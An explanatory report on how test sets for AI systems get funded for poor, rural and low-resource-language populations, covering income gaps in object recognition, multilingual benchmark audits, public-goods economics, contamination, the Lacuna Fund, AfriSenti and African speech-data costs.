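# Who pays for test data on populations that AI markets ignore

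## What test data is, and why some populations have none

A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or examples with known good answers. People use it to measure how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task such as answering questions, transcribing speech, translating text or naming the objects in photographs. To build a test set, somebody has to write or collect the items, and somebody competent has to settle the answers. Universities, companies and governments have built thousands of them, most for English and other languages with plenty of writing online. Few cover people who are poor, live in the countryside, or speak a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it.

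A system learns from training data and is then evaluated on a separate test set. A developer building a medical assistant in Amharic might train it on millions of words of Amharic text, then test it on 300 clinical questions that were not in the training data. Training data has to be large and can be fairly messy. A test set can be small, but its errors do more damage, because a system loses marks for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong.

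Developers use test scores to decide what to fix. They run a new version of a system on many test sets, sort the results by task, language or kind of user, and look for low scores. They then read the failed items, gather training data that might help, retrain the system and rerun the tests. A low score in Portuguese can therefore lead a team to put more staff and money into Portuguese. If a language has no test set, the team's results won't show whether the system handles it badly.

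*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) builds this effect into a formula. Its public scoreboard gives each language a utility, which is the score of the best available system divided by the best possible score. It then averages these utilities across all languages, weighting each language by n^τ, where n is its number of speakers and τ is between 0 and 1. The weights are proportional to speakers when τ is 1 and equal when τ is 0. A language without a test set gets a utility of zero, because nobody can measure how well systems serve its speakers. If a language has a system that works 60% as well as the best possible, its utility rises from 0 to 0.6 when somebody builds a test, even though the system has not changed. This convention is crude, since some unmeasured systems must work tolerably, but it matches what a developer can see. For the task of finding names of people and places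 in text, the 2023 average was 0.4489 when weighted by speakers and 0.0067 when all languages were weighted equally.

### Photographs of homes, sorted by income

Languages are the best-documented part of the gap, but there is also a gap by income. The classic evidence is *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019), in which a team at Facebook AI Research tested six systems that name the objects in a picture. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, in their February 2019 versions, and the sixth was a neural network trained only on public data. The pictures came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in homes to show how people live at different incomes. The team used photographs of 117 kinds of household object from 264 homes in 54 countries, each labelled with the home's country and the household's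 monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. Human annotators counted a system as right if any of its top five guesses matched the object.

All six systems did worse on poor homes. Accuracy for households on less than $50 a month was about 10% lower than for households on more than $3,500. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this by mistake, but the results section is correct.) Accuracy was about 15% higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. In one example, all six systems included "food" among their guesses for a picture of soap in a Nepalese home on $288 a month. For soap in a British home on $1,890 a month, the guesses included sinks, taps and soap dispensers.

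DeVries and colleagues traced the loss to training data. Three of the most popular photo collections held few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers had found most of the pictures by searching the web in English. The annotators were all in the United States, which may have biased their labels, though the team thought the effect was very small.

The evidence on rural life is thinner. The team knew each home's country and income but not whether it was in a village or a city, so its study cannot separate the effects of rural life from those of poverty. Later users of the photographs have sorted them by income, country or continent. Some pictures from poorer homes suggest how village life might affect a system's accuracy. For example, people fetch water from a lake, or use grass or leaves instead of toilet paper. How much of the accuracy loss comes from rural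 life itself remains unmeasured, which is an example of the gap in test data.

The services of 2019 are long out of date, and whether the gap has closed since then depends on which systems one compares. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models, from old ones to the strongest of that year. Between the weakest and the best, accuracy rose by 62.75% on average on three standard tests of unfamiliar images, but by only 18.9% on Dollar Street. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African homes, so the gap between the two continents more than tripled. On GeoDE, a second worldwide collection, the regions improved at similar rates, which suggests that the widening is partly due to the particular photographs in Dollar Street. When the researchers retrained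 only the last layer of a model on more representative pictures, the regional gap fell by over two-thirds on both collections. These were early experiments, but they show how a test set can be used both to find a fault and to check whether a remedy works.

Developers have tested their own systems on the photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's newest image model scored 69.6 on low-income homes and 90.9 on high-income ones. The test asks a system to recognise 94 concepts in 16,073 photographs from 289 households, according to *DINOv2* (2023), the report on the model's predecessor. The gap between rich and poor homes was 26.9 points for an earlier Meta model, 23.1 for the predecessor and 21.3 for the new one. This narrowing seems at odds with the tripling that Richards and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that accuracy on rich homes has come close to a ceiling around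 90, while the 98 models included weak ones that did badly everywhere. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar images. On 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, however, the models that its method favoured gained more accuracy on richer homes than on poorer ones. None of these numbers can be compared with the 10% of 2019, because the scoring rules differ.

Part of the measured gap comes from how the test pictures are labeled. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to words. For each object with N photographs in the collection, they took the N pictures that CLIP matched most strongly to the object's name and counted how many were labeled as that object. For "toilet paper", CLIP found 7.3% of the pictures from the poorest quarter and 86.5% of those from the richest. But several of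 the pictures with that label show newspaper, leaves or grass, and CLIP can hardly be faulted for not matching those to "toilet paper".

In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) then relabelled the collection by what each object is for. A straw mat labelled "bed" became an object used for sleeping, and a clay pot labelled "refrigerator" got its own name. They found that, on average, 38% of the pictures did not show the object named in the original label. Labelling by function narrowed the gap between high-income and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points. The remaining gap appears to be a real weakness of the model. The correction took work by people who knew the homes. Three participants in each of seven countries checked samples of the descriptions, and the team rewrote 1,458 object names by hand.

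### The gap between languages

The most useful recent count for languages comes from *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (October 2026), in which Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research India and the Indian Institute of Technology in Gandhinagar audited 51 multilingual benchmarks. Many benchmarks are bundles of older ones, so the team broke them down into 242 separate datasets, covering 219 languages, and counted each pairing of a dataset with a language once. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to extract from the papers what each dataset covered, how it was built and whether native speakers took part, then checked the results against the papers and data files.

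Many languages have some test data, but most have little. The paper's headline figure is that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check a result for them against a second test. The body of the paper gives 48 of 219 languages, or 22%, so the true share is uncertain, though large either way. The ten best-served languages have tests in a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task, which include reasoning, coding and following instructions. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically have tests in one to three kinds, mostly translation and sorting texts by sentiment or topic. For tests of safety, such as whether a system produces abuse or dangerous advice, the team found roughly 25 pairings of a dataset with a language, almost all of them for well-resourced languages. The audit includes only two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

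Translations from English make up 56% of the pairings counted by Uppadhyay and colleagues. Translation is the cheapest way to cover many languages at once, but it brings English subject matter and unnatural phrasing with it. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 61.4% of the benchmark papers from 2021 to 2024 used material originally written in the language. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. A test translated into thirty languages is one paper for Wu and colleagues and thirty pairings for Uppadhyay and colleagues. Original material is common in languages that have many papers, and the rest get translations. Wu and colleagues also found that, for Chinese, models' scores on a locally written test had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments of the same models, against 0.47 and 0.49 for translated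 tests.

Even when a test exists, developers may not run it. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 35% reported no multilingual test, and only four releases reported a safety test in languages other than English. Developers made almost no use of the tests that speakers had written from scratch for African and Indian languages.

A language gets more research when the countries where it is spoken have larger economies, according to earlier work cited by Song and colleagues. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, found a similar pattern in five large collections of captioned images. The share of captions that mention a country tracks its share of world output, with an average correlation of 0.78. They also audited eleven text benchmarks. All sixteen resources have some documentation of where their material came from, but none specifies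 whose needs its scores represent. Poverty does not explain every gap. Portuguese has many speakers with money to spend, yet it was among the most under-served languages on the GlobalBench scoreboard in 2023 because popular multilingual tests had left it out. The theory of public goods explains why the gap for Portuguese needs a different remedy from the gap for Bambara, a language of Mali.

### Why the market leaves tests unbuilt

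A public good, such as street lighting, is something that people can use without leaving less for others and cannot easily be kept from using. A test set on a public website fits this definition, at least when it is new, because a hundred laboratories can run it without using it up and its builder has no practical way to charge them. Markets tend to produce too little of such goods, and they can fail in two ways that look alike from outside.

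Suppose a test set for some language costs $40,000 to build, and eight developers sell products to that language's speakers. Each developer would gain $7,000 from having the test, by finding faults early and keeping customers. Together they would gain $56,000, so the test is worth building. But a developer that built it alone would lose $33,000. If all eight split the cost equally, each pays $5,000 and gains $2,000 overall.

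The developers might still not split the bill, because each does better if the others pay. With seven payers, the share rises to about $5,714, so each payer gains about $1,286 while the eighth developer gets the full $7,000 benefit without paying. With six payers, the share is about $6,667 and the gain shrinks to about $333. With five, the share is $8,000, which is more than the benefit, so nobody would join. At least six must therefore pay, and up to two can avoid paying. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from something that others paid for, and it leaves each developer waiting for another to pay. A consortium can solve the problem with a rule that no pledge binds unless all eight sign. A developer that refuses then gets no test, so it does $2,000 better by signing.

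Suppose a test set also costs $40,000 for a language with five million speakers, most of them poor farmers. A system that worked properly in that language would save each speaker time and spare them bad advice, a benefit worth $2 a year per person, or $10 million in total. Hardly any of that would reach developers, because the speakers buy no subscriptions and advertisers pay little to reach them. If each of the eight developers would gain $500, their combined gain would be $4,000, so they would be $36,000 short even if they all agreed to share the cost. The obstacle is the speakers' low purchasing power rather than free riding. They would benefit greatly but have too little money to create market demand.

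Collecting money for a test set from the people it would serve is impractical, even though $40,000 spread over five million people is less than a cent each, which even very poor people could afford. Collecting a cent from a farmer costs more than a cent, and each farmer would have reason to let the others pay. The cent also buys only the test, and somebody must then spend far more on training data, repairs and a service that reaches people's phones. The market is far from these users. *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that two-thirds of the world's poor live in Africa, and that of those, two-thirds have no internet access and 80% do not speak English. Money for their test sets has to come from outside the market, from a government, a foundation, or a company acting for some reason other than sales. Such a payer may fund the work directly or offer an advance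 market commitment, a binding promise to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a set standard.

Most cases combine the two failures. A language like Igbo has many speakers, some of them well off, so several developers might gain a little from a test in it. A consortium could then cover part of the cost and a donor the rest. The amounts also depend on what the test costs, which few projects publish.

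### What a test set costs

The study by Alhanai and colleagues is an exception. The team, from Ghamut Corporation in Michigan and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, had two English tests translated into eight African languages that together have more than 160 million speakers: Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Sepedi, Shona, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga. The first test, WinoGrande, has 3,674 short puzzles in which the reader must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The team took 688 questions on clinical knowledge, college medicine and virology from the second, a large exam-style test called MMLU.

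For WinoGrande, the team hired freelancers through Upwork. For each language, one translator translated the text, a second person checked and corrected it, and two others rated the result. The medical questions went to a translation firm with experience in the subject. The bills came to $40,218.78.

| Work | Bill | Cost per item per language |
|---|---|---|
| Translating WinoGrande | $15,126.40 | about $0.51 |
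| Checking and correcting it | $9,179.37 | about $0.31 |
| Rating its quality and cultural fit | $4,680.72 | about $0.16 |
| Translating the medical questions | $11,232.29 | about $2.04 |

The last column shows the average cost per question per language, across eight languages. Checking and rating took up nearly half of the money spent on WinoGrande. The checkers changed 4.9% of the items in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona. After correction, both raters called only 0.2% of items completely wrong. The raters also marked about a fifth of the items as strange, incoherent or disrespectful for a typical speaker, or as possibly so. Careful translation can't fix this, because the puzzles are about American life.

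With that money, the team measured a gap nobody had measured before: GPT-4o, then the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison, scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower in African languages than in English. That is an average over these eight languages and three that already had translations. In Bambara, the model answered 50.2% of the WinoGrande puzzles correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. Developers have since replaced the model, but the questions are free to download, so anyone can test a newer one on them.

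Wu and colleagues produced the best-known cost estimate for the whole field. They searched 370,000 papers, kept 2,024 that presented labelled test data in languages other than English, and estimated that the datasets had cost more than $11 million from 2021 to 2024. They multiplied the number of examples by an assumed average price of $0.10 per example. The total implies about 110 million examples and averages roughly $5,400 a paper.

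Averaged over both tests, the eight-language project paid about $1.15 for each finished item, more than eleven times the flat ten cents. That covers only outside labour, not the team's salaries or the original authors' work on the English questions. At $1.15 each, the 110 million examples would cost about $127 million. That figure is no more reliable than the $11 million, because very large datasets often consist of text that researchers gathered from news sites or social media with labels already attached, at well under ten cents per example. A single price also ignores the fact that cost per item rises where tests are missing. A careful small test in a language with few trained translators may cost dollars per item, while a large automatic one in German may cost a fraction of a cent. The $11 million also omits unpaid work by volunteers and students, as well as translation tests and tests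 that combine text with pictures, both of which Wu and colleagues left out of their count.

The calculation also leaves out quality. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) sampled twelve Icelandic tests, and three of them, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They found no valid items in the sample from one machine-translated test. In another, fewer than 10% were valid, though that sample had only 28 items and the markers agreed poorly. In a third, 20% were valid. The Icelandic version of WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted, had no severely flawed items. If a machine-translated item costs ten cents and one in five is usable, a usable item costs fifty cents, and somebody still has to pay an Icelandic speaker to identify it, though Iceland is a rich country with linguists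 available to do this.

Elsewhere, too few people are qualified to check the answers. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, a survey of a decade's work, Marivate (2026) argues that the supply of people able to judge an AI system's output has fallen behind the speed at which developers can produce systems. Older systems sorted texts into categories, and a literate speaker could mark the answers. Judging whether a long answer is fluent, accurate, safe and culturally appropriate takes much more skill. Marivate discloses working within the African language research community, and the survey covers a selection of papers, not all of them. But its coverage figures come from published sources. A major benchmark for African languages covers 64 of the continent's 2,144, and 20 have a regional language model. If the same few qualified people must serve every new project,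 their fees should rise as funding grows, so doubling a budget may buy less than twice as many tests.

### Why a test wears out

Paying once is not enough, because a free and open test set becomes less useful with age. Test material gets into training data, a problem called contamination, and scores then overstate ability. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers collect enormous amounts of training text from the web, where the test and its answers are posted. A model trained on them can repeat the answers without being able to do the task.

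Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs that seven recent models had been trained on the test items in nine multilingual datasets. They had a large language model rewrite each item nine times without changing its meaning, then compared each model's performance on the original and the rewrites. A model that does distinctly better on the original was probably trained on it. The method flagged 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older test of recognising paraphrases, 45.5% for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 21.0% for the African version of MGSM. The rates for three newer tests were 0.0%, 1.0% and 1.7%, no more than chance would produce at the threshold they used. Older and better-known tests seem more likely to have been in the training data.

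These measurements are uncertain in places. Meta paid for FLORES, a translation test, and gave it away, and later checkers found errors in it. Earlier methods flagged all seven models examined on FLORES, while the rewriting method flagged 1.2% of the pairings. The earlier methods detect overlapping text, whereas the rewriting method detects memorised answers. The rewriting also depends on a model that writes less well in low-resource languages, so a clean result there may mean only that the detector is weak.

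Contamination is particularly harmful to the populations with the fewest tests. If a language has only one test set and it leaks, there is no other evidence of how well models handle that language. A famous English test translated into Shona may be partly compromised before anyone uses it, because a model that has learned the English version scores higher on translations, as earlier work cited in the audit found. Alhanai and colleagues chose WinoGrande and MMLU because they were so widely used.

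Contamination also complicates the idea of a test as a public good. Running a test takes nothing from other users, but once it is published, its questions can leak into training data. A developer that carefully filters them out will look worse than a rival that does not. Uppadhyay and colleagues found no analysis of contamination in 87% of the 23 model releases they examined.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions are kept secret by whoever runs it. Developers submit a system or its answers and get back a score. Because the questions never reach the web, they stay out of training data for much longer. But if the test holder sends questions to a model running on the developer's own computers, the developer could in principle keep them, and only a contract prevents this.

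When test data is kept secret, outsiders cannot inspect the questions for mistakes or study which ones a system failed, and they depend on the holder's competence and goodwill. Researchers may also pass over a protected test for convenience, as Meta's did in one of the video tests of DINOv3. The organisers of YouTube-VOS, a test of following objects through a video, published the training videos with their answers but kept the validation answers behind an evaluation server. Meta's researchers split the public training videos into 2,758 for training and 690 for scoring, because they wanted the same arrangement as in another dataset. For a language that few developers care about, each added inconvenience makes it more likely that nobody runs the test at all.

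A held-out test can earn money because its holder can refuse to run it for developers who do not pay. This makes it less of a public good and easier to fund, at least when developers have money at stake. When they would gain almost nothing from supporting a language, a fee would only drive them away, so the donor who built the test has to keep paying to run it.

Both open and held-out tests need upkeep, including corrections. An open test needs new items as the old ones leak. A held-out test needs a server, computing time, and staff to answer developers and guard the questions. In the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test that its makers described as the work of fluent experts, Ingimundarson and colleagues found a list of countries in which "Turkey" had been translated as the Icelandic word for the bird. The mistranslated option was the correct answer. Fixing an error like this takes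 a minute, but someone has to be responsible for the file. Replacing a fifth of the eight-language African set each year would cost about $8,000 a year at 2024 prices, excluding salaries.

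## The Lacuna Fund and later grants for African languages

The most direct way to pay for test data is a grant, in which a donor gives a team money in advance for work it has promised to do. Economists call this push funding. It suits researchers who have no capital, but the donor loses the money if the work fails. The Lacuna Fund, whose name means "gap", began making such grants in 2020 for data on people whom AI systems serve badly. The Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charity Google.org, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the German development agency GIZ launched it that July with $4 million. Wellcome and the Gordon and Betty Moore, Patrick J. McGovern and Robert Wood Johnson foundations joined in 2021. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy in the United States, ran the fund's office and handled its money.

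Only one of the Lacuna Fund's eight donors, Google.org, had ties to a company that builds AI systems, so the fund did little about free riding among developers. Its money mainly made up for low purchasing power, since most grants served farmers, patients and speakers of languages that bring developers little revenue.

### How the fund chose its projects

The fund published calls for proposals, each on one subject. *Lessons Learned from Lacuna Fund's First Year of Funding* (Blum and Pratt Miles, 2021) describes the first two. The agriculture call of July 2020 offered up to $500,000 per project. Of the 121 teams that applied, 91 were eligible and six won grants. The language call followed in September 2020, and of its 67 applicant teams, 63 were eligible and ten won grants. Suggested budgets for the language call were $20,000 to $100,000 for work on one task or language, with a cap of $250,000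 for larger projects.

Lacuna Fund's *Language RFP 2020* (2020) required the lead organisation to be headquartered in Africa or have a substantial partner there. Many international organisations tried to meet a similar condition in the agriculture call by naming their own subsidiaries as the local partners.

Meridian's staff checked eligibility, then a technical panel of specialists, some from the region, reviewed the proposals and chose a final group by consensus. The panel had also decided what the call should ask for. It turned down many proposals that relied on volunteers to label the data without explaining how the team would recruit or motivate them. Reviewers also marked proposals down for leaving out basic quantities, such as hours of speech or numbers of sentences. Budgets and timetables seemed to be what most often stopped applicants from finishing the form, based on Blum and Pratt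 Miles's informal look at abandoned applications. In agriculture, about half the proposals from early-career researchers were ineligible.

Thirty of the 63 eligible language proposals included a benchmark, but Blum and Pratt Miles described the ten winners as producing training datasets. Some of the winners later made test sets too. The fund's totals combine both kinds of data, so they don't show how much was spent on test sets.

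Grantees had to publish their data under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, copy and use it with credit. They could choose a stricter licence to protect privacy or prevent harm. The rule covered both training and test data, though only tests are at risk of contamination, which happens when models are trained on the test data. The fund could have asked grantees for held-out tests, but someone would have had to run them after the grant ended.

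### What $9.4 million produced

Between 2020 and 2022 the fund committed about $9.4 million to 59 projects covering 54 countries. Language work received 21 grants, the most of any subject, totaling $2.3 million. These averaged about $110,000 each, compared with about $159,000 across all subjects. The other grants went to agriculture, health, and the effects of climate on health and energy.

These figures come from the *Lacuna Fund Learning and Evaluation Report* by Chinyamakobvu, Govender and colleagues (2023), who worked for Data Innovators, a firm that the fund's office hired to evaluate the fund. Between January and August 2023 they interviewed 20 grantees and 13 prominent people in the field, surveyed 21 grantees and applicants and 48 potential users of the data, and held workshops with 11 of the fund's own representatives. They also reviewed all 59 grant records and about 130 documents,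 and ran a session with 17 grantees at a meeting in Kigali.

The evaluation was less independent than an outside audit. IDRC, one of the fund's founders, paid for it, and the report lists three Meridian staff members under "oversight and contributors". As many as 11 of the 13 prominent people had sat on the fund's committees or panels, advised it, or worked for it under contract. Their praise for the fund therefore carries little weight, and the counts and unflattering findings are more useful.

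By 18 August 2023, 17 of the 59 projects (29%) had finished, publishing more than 30 datasets. The fund had awarded 17 of the grants only in 2022, but at most about 40% of the earlier projects had finished. Most grantees reported delays. Collecting the data alone often took several months, and a one-year grant was too short for some projects, such as those that needed data from particular seasons. Teams also waited for contracts, research permits and, in some cases, the second instalment of their grant.

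Lacuna Fund's *Lessons Learned* (2022) lists other problems that first-round grantees described. Paying translators and annotators in several countries was hard, and some volunteers expected money when they were to receive something in kind. Translators in conflict areas such as Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, went offline without notice. Some translators started from Google Translate's output, which is especially harmful in a test set because the reference translations then contain patterns from a system that people may want to test.

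The evaluators did not measure the quality of the data. The fund had just hired an adviser to do so, and only three people in the user survey had downloaded a dataset and could rate it. Grantees worried about maintaining their data. The evaluators found that 86% of them had or were writing a plan to sustain it, but nobody assessed how detailed the plans were. The most common strategy was to build a model with the data, which may keep people interested but does not correct errors or replace leaked questions. Some agriculture teams with large image collections knew they would still need paid online storage after their grants ended.

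### What downloads and citations show

The datasets had 407,500 downloads and 19 citations by August 2023. Kencorpus, a collection of text and speech in Swahili, Dholuo and dialects of Luhya, accounted for about 312,000 of the downloads, or 77%. The other 16 projects had about 95,000 recorded downloads in total, though some of the sites that host them do not count downloads.

A download count records requests for files, so one person can produce many of them. If a site counts each file separately, someone who fetches a collection of 1,000 recordings adds 1,000 to the total, and programs that automatically copy websites can add more. The count also does not show whether a developer used the files for training, for testing, or not at all. It can be too low as well, because when other researchers copy a dataset into a larger collection, it gains users who never visit the original page.

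Citations are better evidence that somebody read about the data and found it worth mentioning. But papers take time to appear, and most of these datasets were new in 2023. Use by companies that test products privately would not show up in citations either. The most informative count for a test set would be the number of developers who report scores on it, but the evaluators did not collect that.

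Their survey suggests that few people knew of the datasets. They sent it out through the fund's own mailing list and social media accounts, which should have reached people likelier than most to know of them, but 34 of the 48 who answered did not. Three had downloaded a dataset, and one of the three had used it, to train rather than test a model that recognises maize fields. The grantees themselves were the main users, and 11 of the 20 interviewed were already building models with the data they had collected. The survey was too small to show how many users there were worldwide, but it makes it hard to treat the 407,500 downloads as a count of people.

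### From a Nigerian grant to a test of language models

The Lacuna Fund supported a project to collect and label social media text in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba (*Announcing Our Second Round of Funding for Datasets for Low Resource Languages*, 2021). HausaNLP, the research group at Bayero University in Kano behind the project, called it SentiNaija and also included Nigerian Pidgin. *NaijaSenti* (Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues, 2022) presents the resulting test, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment, meaning whether the writer's attitude is positive, negative or neutral.

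A larger team then added ten languages, including Amharic and Xitsonga, and published the combined dataset as *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023). The Lacuna Fund paid part of the cost, but the team also thanked volunteer annotators, so the grant amount understates the work involved. Twitter's search tools recognised Amharic but no other African language, so the researchers had to find tweets by location and by lists of common words. For most languages, three native speakers labelled each tweet, and the team used the majority label and discarded tweets on which all three disagreed.

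Of AfriSenti's roughly 112,000 tweets, about 64,000 are for training, about 14,000 are for adjusting a system during development, and the remaining 34,321 are for testing. About half of the test tweets are in the four Nigerian languages. For Amharic, the team reused somebody else's training tweets but made a new test set, because the old one was already public. Oromo and Tigrinya had too little data for a training portion, so a system tested on them has to learn the task from other languages.

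The quality of the test labels varies by language. The researchers measured agreement between annotators on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Hausa scored 0.66 and Oromo 0.20, and the team reported severe problems with the Oromo labels. A model's score on the 2,097 tweets in the Oromo test may therefore partly reflect the annotators' confusion. Some of the difficulty comes from the languages themselves. In Igbo, two almost identical written sentences can be an insult or a compliment depending on intonation, which a tweet does not show.

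Researchers used the data at once in *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), a public competition to build systems for a shared task, with more than 200 participants. The data then became one of 22 datasets in *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), which tests models in 64 African languages on 15 kinds of task, such as translating, answering exam questions and detecting hate speech. Its makers have since extended it to later models.

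Ojo and colleagues ran 12 language models on the full collection. They combined AfriSenti with a smaller test of film reviews into one sentiment score out of 100. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 68.0. AfroXLMR, a much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples of the task, scored 72.1. The AfriSenti training data that a grant paid for therefore helped a small model beat the large general models of 2024, and AfriSenti's test data made it possible to measure the difference. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

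Another of the 2020 language grants shows the same effect more strongly. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, won money to label the grammar and the names of people and places in news text for 20 languages. AfroBench includes two Masakhane tests that closely match this description, each covering 20 languages. On the names test, GPT-4o scored 40.7 and the specially trained model 84.6. On the grammar test, the scores were 62.8 and 89.4.

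AfroBench also shows what it costs to use an existing test set. The team spent about $2,500 on running Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same on GPT-4o, and $1,200 on a service that hosts open models. Google and OpenAI gave credits towards the work, and Microsoft and Canadian research bodies gave money. Companies whose models were tested therefore paid part of the cost of testing them. They had not paid for the sentiment data, except through Google.org's contribution to the Lacuna Fund.

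To save money, Ojo and colleagues also made a shorter version with seven datasets and 14 African languages, which they used to test newer models such as GPT-4.1. The seven datasets include three from *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier set of African-language tests, but not AfriSenti. On the shorter version, GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages, a gap of 19 points. The gap for Google's open model Gemma 2 27B was 37 points.

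These scores could be too high. Ojo and colleagues could not check whether the test items were in the models' training data, because developers disclose too little about it. AfriSenti is on a public website with its answers, so contamination is a clear risk. Updating it would also be harder than making it was, because the team collected the tweets before Twitter changed its data access policy in 2023.

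AfriSenti's terms also forbid commercial or government use without its creators' approval, because a state could use sentiment analysis to find and suppress critics. This is one of the cases where preventing harm justified departing from the fund's open licence. But a company that sees little profit in Hausa may not seek approval just to check its product in that language.

### The office closes and the fund moves

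In March 2025, Lacuna Fund (2025) announced 18 new datasets. On 12 May, the Meridian Institute (2025) said that it would close after 28 years, blaming a shrinking supply of projects, recent policy shifts and a poor funding climate for American non-profits. Its chairman said it was "out of runway". The institute planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September, and it began looking for institutions to take over its programmes.

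In July, a group of institutions in Africa and Latin America took over leadership of the fund: the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS) in Nairobi, Chile's national AI centre CENIA, Masakhane, and two research groups at the University of Pretoria. Lacuna Fund reported in its handover notice that its grants had produced more than 75 datasets, 44 of which were available through its website. The fund stopped updating the site but promised to keep it online until a new repository opened.

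The closure put the datasets at less risk than it might have, because grantees had mostly published them on general-purpose sites that do not depend on Meridian, such as Zenodo, GitHub and Harvard Dataverse. The fund's website gave people a single place to find them. The 2023 survey had already shown that few people knew of the data, and new datasets are harder to find now that the catalogue is no longer updated.

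ACTS became the new office. In January 2026 it brought the steering committee to Nairobi to plan the next phase, as the fund's current strategy was nearing its end. Soy (2026), in *Advancing the AI Frontier in the Global South through Quality Datasets*, described the meeting and several projects. Researchers in Kenya were building language tools from existing Lacuna datasets, the clearest sign that the older data is still in use. Other researchers were developing a language tool for a marginalised community in Cameroon and a way to detect cancer on black skin in Senegal. Soy argued for money to maintain datasets and host them long-term, and for tracking who uses them. The evaluators had found the same gaps in 2023. Soy gave no figures for how much the datasets had been used or repaired since the handover.

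The data outlasted the organisation that managed the grants, but the grants left no permanent budget for correcting it. Oromo speakers who find a mislabelled tweet in AfriSenti depend on the goodwill of researchers who finished the dataset years ago to correct it.

### Speech grants and the cost of an hour

Several later grants funded work on speech, which matters to people who cannot read well or whose phones have no keyboard for their language. The largest project, African Next Voices, received $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation and additional funding from Meta, and recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead it, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's report on a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. By October 2025 its researchers had been working for two years (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare,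 *African languages for AI*, 2025).

A second project, NaijaVoices, cost over $600,000. It produced 1,800 hours of speech in Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, according to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which describes a similar collection for Kenya. That is roughly $330 or more per hour.

| Project | Money counted | Hours | Languages | Cost per hour | Cost per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices | $2.2 million | 9,000 | 18 | about $244 | about $122,000 |
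| NaijaVoices | $600,000 | 1,800 | 3 | about $333 | about $200,000 |

African Next Voices looks about a quarter cheaper per hour, but the comparison is weak because its total leaves out Meta's contribution and the other project's total is only a lower limit. If Meta had added $800,000, the two projects would have cost the same per hour.

Hour counts also depend on whether they measure raw or processed recordings. The Bambara part of African Next Voices began with 612 hours of recordings, and its main dataset holds about 423 hours after processing, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025). If the whole project shrank by the same proportion, its 9,000 hours would fall to about 6,200, and the Gates money alone would come to about $354 an hour, more than the rate for NaijaVoices. It is uncertain whether the 9,000 hours are raw or processed in every language,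 since the national teams publish their data separately. The South African part, for example, has its own paper, *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025).

Transcription also adds to the cost. Before a recording can be used to test speech recognition, someone has to listen to it and type out what was said, which can take much longer than making the recording. *WAXAL* (2026), another African speech collection, includes about 11,760 hours without transcripts in addition to its annotated speech. A single price per hour for both would make the transcribed speech look much cheaper than it was.

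Some hours of recorded speech cost less because the recordings are more alike. The Bambara team recorded people in the south of Mali, near the capital, to limit the variety of accents. The 512 speakers were not evenly split between men and women because of cultural and security constraints. Uniform speech makes it easier to train a first system, but a test set drawn from the same recordings would overstate how well the system works for people elsewhere in Mali.

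Older and smaller grants may look expensive per hour of speech. Kencorpus has 177 hours, so if it received the average Lacuna language grant of $110,000, each hour cost about $620. But that money also paid for a collection of written texts, and small projects spread fixed costs, such as recruiting speakers and training transcribers, over fewer hours.

Most of these hours are training data. African Next Voices averages 500 hours per language and NaijaVoices 600, while a useful first test might need ten. At $244 an hour, ten hours would cost $2,440, or perhaps three times that with extra checks on the transcripts. A donor already paying for training data could add a test for a few thousand dollars per language. The test would need speakers who are not in the training recordings, because familiar voices would inflate the system's score.

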